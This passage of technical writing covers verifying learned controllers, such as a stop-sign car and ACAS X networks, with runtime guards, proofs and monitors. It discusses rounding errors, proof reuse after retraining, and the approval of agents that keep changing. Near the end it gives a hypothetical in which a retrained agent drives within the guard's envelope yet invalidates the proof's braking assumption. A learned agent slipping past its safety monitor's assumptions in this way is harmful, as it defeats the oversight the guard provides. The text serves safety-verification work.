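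Rounding can make a system violate a property that was correctly proved. Verifiers often model networks with exact real numbers, whereas a car's computer stores each number with limited precision. Suppose a network computes its command as (−5 + 1,000,000,000) − 1,000,000,000. The exact result is −5, which is full braking for the stop-sign car. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near a billion are 64 apart, so adding −5 changes nothing, the result is 0 and the car coasts. Ordinary networks seldom contain such large numbers, and their rounding errors are tiny compared with a car's braking distance. But the order of the additions can differ between two processors, so a proof with no margin may hold on one and fail on the other.

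VeriPhy, the tool chain from the highway study, deals with this for monitors. It takes the proved dL model and the monitor that ModelPlex derives from it, and replaces each real number with a pair of machine numbers that enclose it. The monitor then accepts an action only if its condition holds for the whole enclosed range. A compiler that has been proved correct translates the result into machine code. For example, at 10 m/s and a reaction time of 0.1 s, the stop-sign car needs 11.414 m to accelerate safely. If distances are stored in whole centimetres, the monitor would have to round this up to 11.42 m, because 11.41 m is too short.

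### What each change requires

How much of this work a developer has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What remains valid | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining an agent behind a guard | The envelope, its proof and the monitor | Tests of the proof's assumptions, if the agent now drives differently |
| Retraining a network that has no guard | The envelope and its proof | The check of the network against the envelope |
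| A new value for a constant, such as braking strength | The proof, if it covers all values of the constant | The number in the monitor and any network check |
| A new action | The invariant | The guard for that action |
| New equations of motion | Often the safety requirement | The envelope, the proof, the monitors and any network check |
| A new hazard | The parts of the proof that don't involve it | The model, and everything that depends on the changed part |

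The first row is the strongest argument for a guard. As Fulton and Platzer point out, JSC's theorem covers any learned policy. The developer can therefore retrain the agent every night, or let it learn while it drives, without repeating the proof.

An invariant of the kind CESAR finds remains safe when the agent gains a new action, though it may no longer be the largest possible. Every state needs at least one action that keeps the system inside the invariant, and adding an action doesn't remove the ones that already do this. Suppose the stop-sign car, which could only brake fully or accelerate, learns to coast. The invariant v² ≤ 2b(m−x) still holds, and only the guard for coasting is missing. The car covers vε in one cycle and then needs v²/2b to stop, so at 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 s it may coast if the sign is at least 11 m away.

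A new hazard, such as a truck close behind the car, can invalidate the fallback and the old invariant that depends on it. In a related case, the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues did not yet cover an advisory that the developers of ACAS X had recently added for encounters with several aircraft.

When the equations of motion change, the developer can use the model updates that preserve proofs, run CESAR again or ask a language model for a new proof. The last two take from under a minute to about two hours on the small problems tested so far. A change in the physics can also invalidate earlier checks made directly on a network. At 10 m/s, the tiny stop-sign network satisfied the narrow envelope for b = 5 m/s² but fails for b = 4 m/s², because at 13.5 m from the sign it brakes at 3.5 m/s² and the new monitor accepts only 4 m/s².

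### Reusing earlier proofs

The ACAS X proofs have already been reused beyond the software they were written for. Jeannin and colleagues made their model and proofs independent of any particular score table, so they only had to repeat the comparison when the table changed. They did this for version 13 in their 2015 paper. Teuber and colleagues later took an envelope from the dL verification of ACAS X and checked neural networks against it. The effort of the original proofs seems more reasonable when they can be reused for several generations of the agent.

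The network half is harder to reuse, because retraining usually changes every weight a little. One approach is to start the verifier from the old proof's list of cases, so that it can concentrate on those that no longer work. Suppose retraining moves the two thresholds of the tiny network from 12 and 19 m to 11.8 and 18.8 m. The old proof split the range at 19 m. With that split alone, the bounds for the new network below 19 m are −5.2 and 2.2, too loose to show that the output stays between −5 and 2. One more split at 18.8 m completes the proof. ReachECO similarly keeps earlier results that a repair doesn't affect.

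A developer can also use a margin in the old proof. The specification for the car in the crosswind allows the network to deviate from a formula by 1.25. If the old network never deviates by more than 1.0, and the new one never differs from the old by more than 0.2, the new network deviates by at most 1.2 and the safety proof still applies. The developer has to prove the 0.2 bound for all inputs, which is a separate verification problem, though possibly an easier one if the two networks are nearly the same. The envelope must also leave room for small changes, as one that allows every safe acceleration does. The approach fails if the envelope requires exactly full braking, because even −4.999 would violate it.

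Based on the running times Teuber and colleagues report, checking all eight collision-avoidance networks one after another without any reuse takes about 28 hours. That would be acceptable for monthly updates but is far too slow for an agent that learns while it operates. Even the cruise-control check takes 124 seconds, which is 1,240 control cycles of 0.1 s. The network could change in every cycle, and an agent that changes that often needs a guard.

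### Approving an agent that keeps changing

Whoever approves a system with a guard could in principle examine the guard once and then let the developer update the agent freely. The proof supports this, but the evidence for its assumptions may not, because the developer collected that evidence while an earlier agent controlled the system.

Suppose the old agent braked gently, so the brakes stayed cool and delivered more than 5 m/s² in every test. The new agent saves time by approaching each stop sign fast and braking hard, which the envelope allows. After twenty such stops, the brakes are hot and deliver only 4 m/s². The proof's assumption about braking is now false, even though the guard, the proof and the car haven't changed. Assumptions about perception can fail in the same way if the new agent drives faster or closer to other vehicles than the old agent did when the developer measured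 the detector's errors.

The person approving the system could therefore require the guard to keep the car within the tested conditions as well as the envelope. If the developer tested the brakes only up to a certain temperature, the guard could slow the car down before the brakes get that hot. The new agent could then use any behaviour within the tested range, and the developer would need new tests only to extend that range. This works for conditions the car can measure, such as speed and brake temperature. For other conditions, the developer would have to compare recorded drives of the old and new agents before each release, looking for situations the new agent encounters more often, such as approaching a sign against a low sun.
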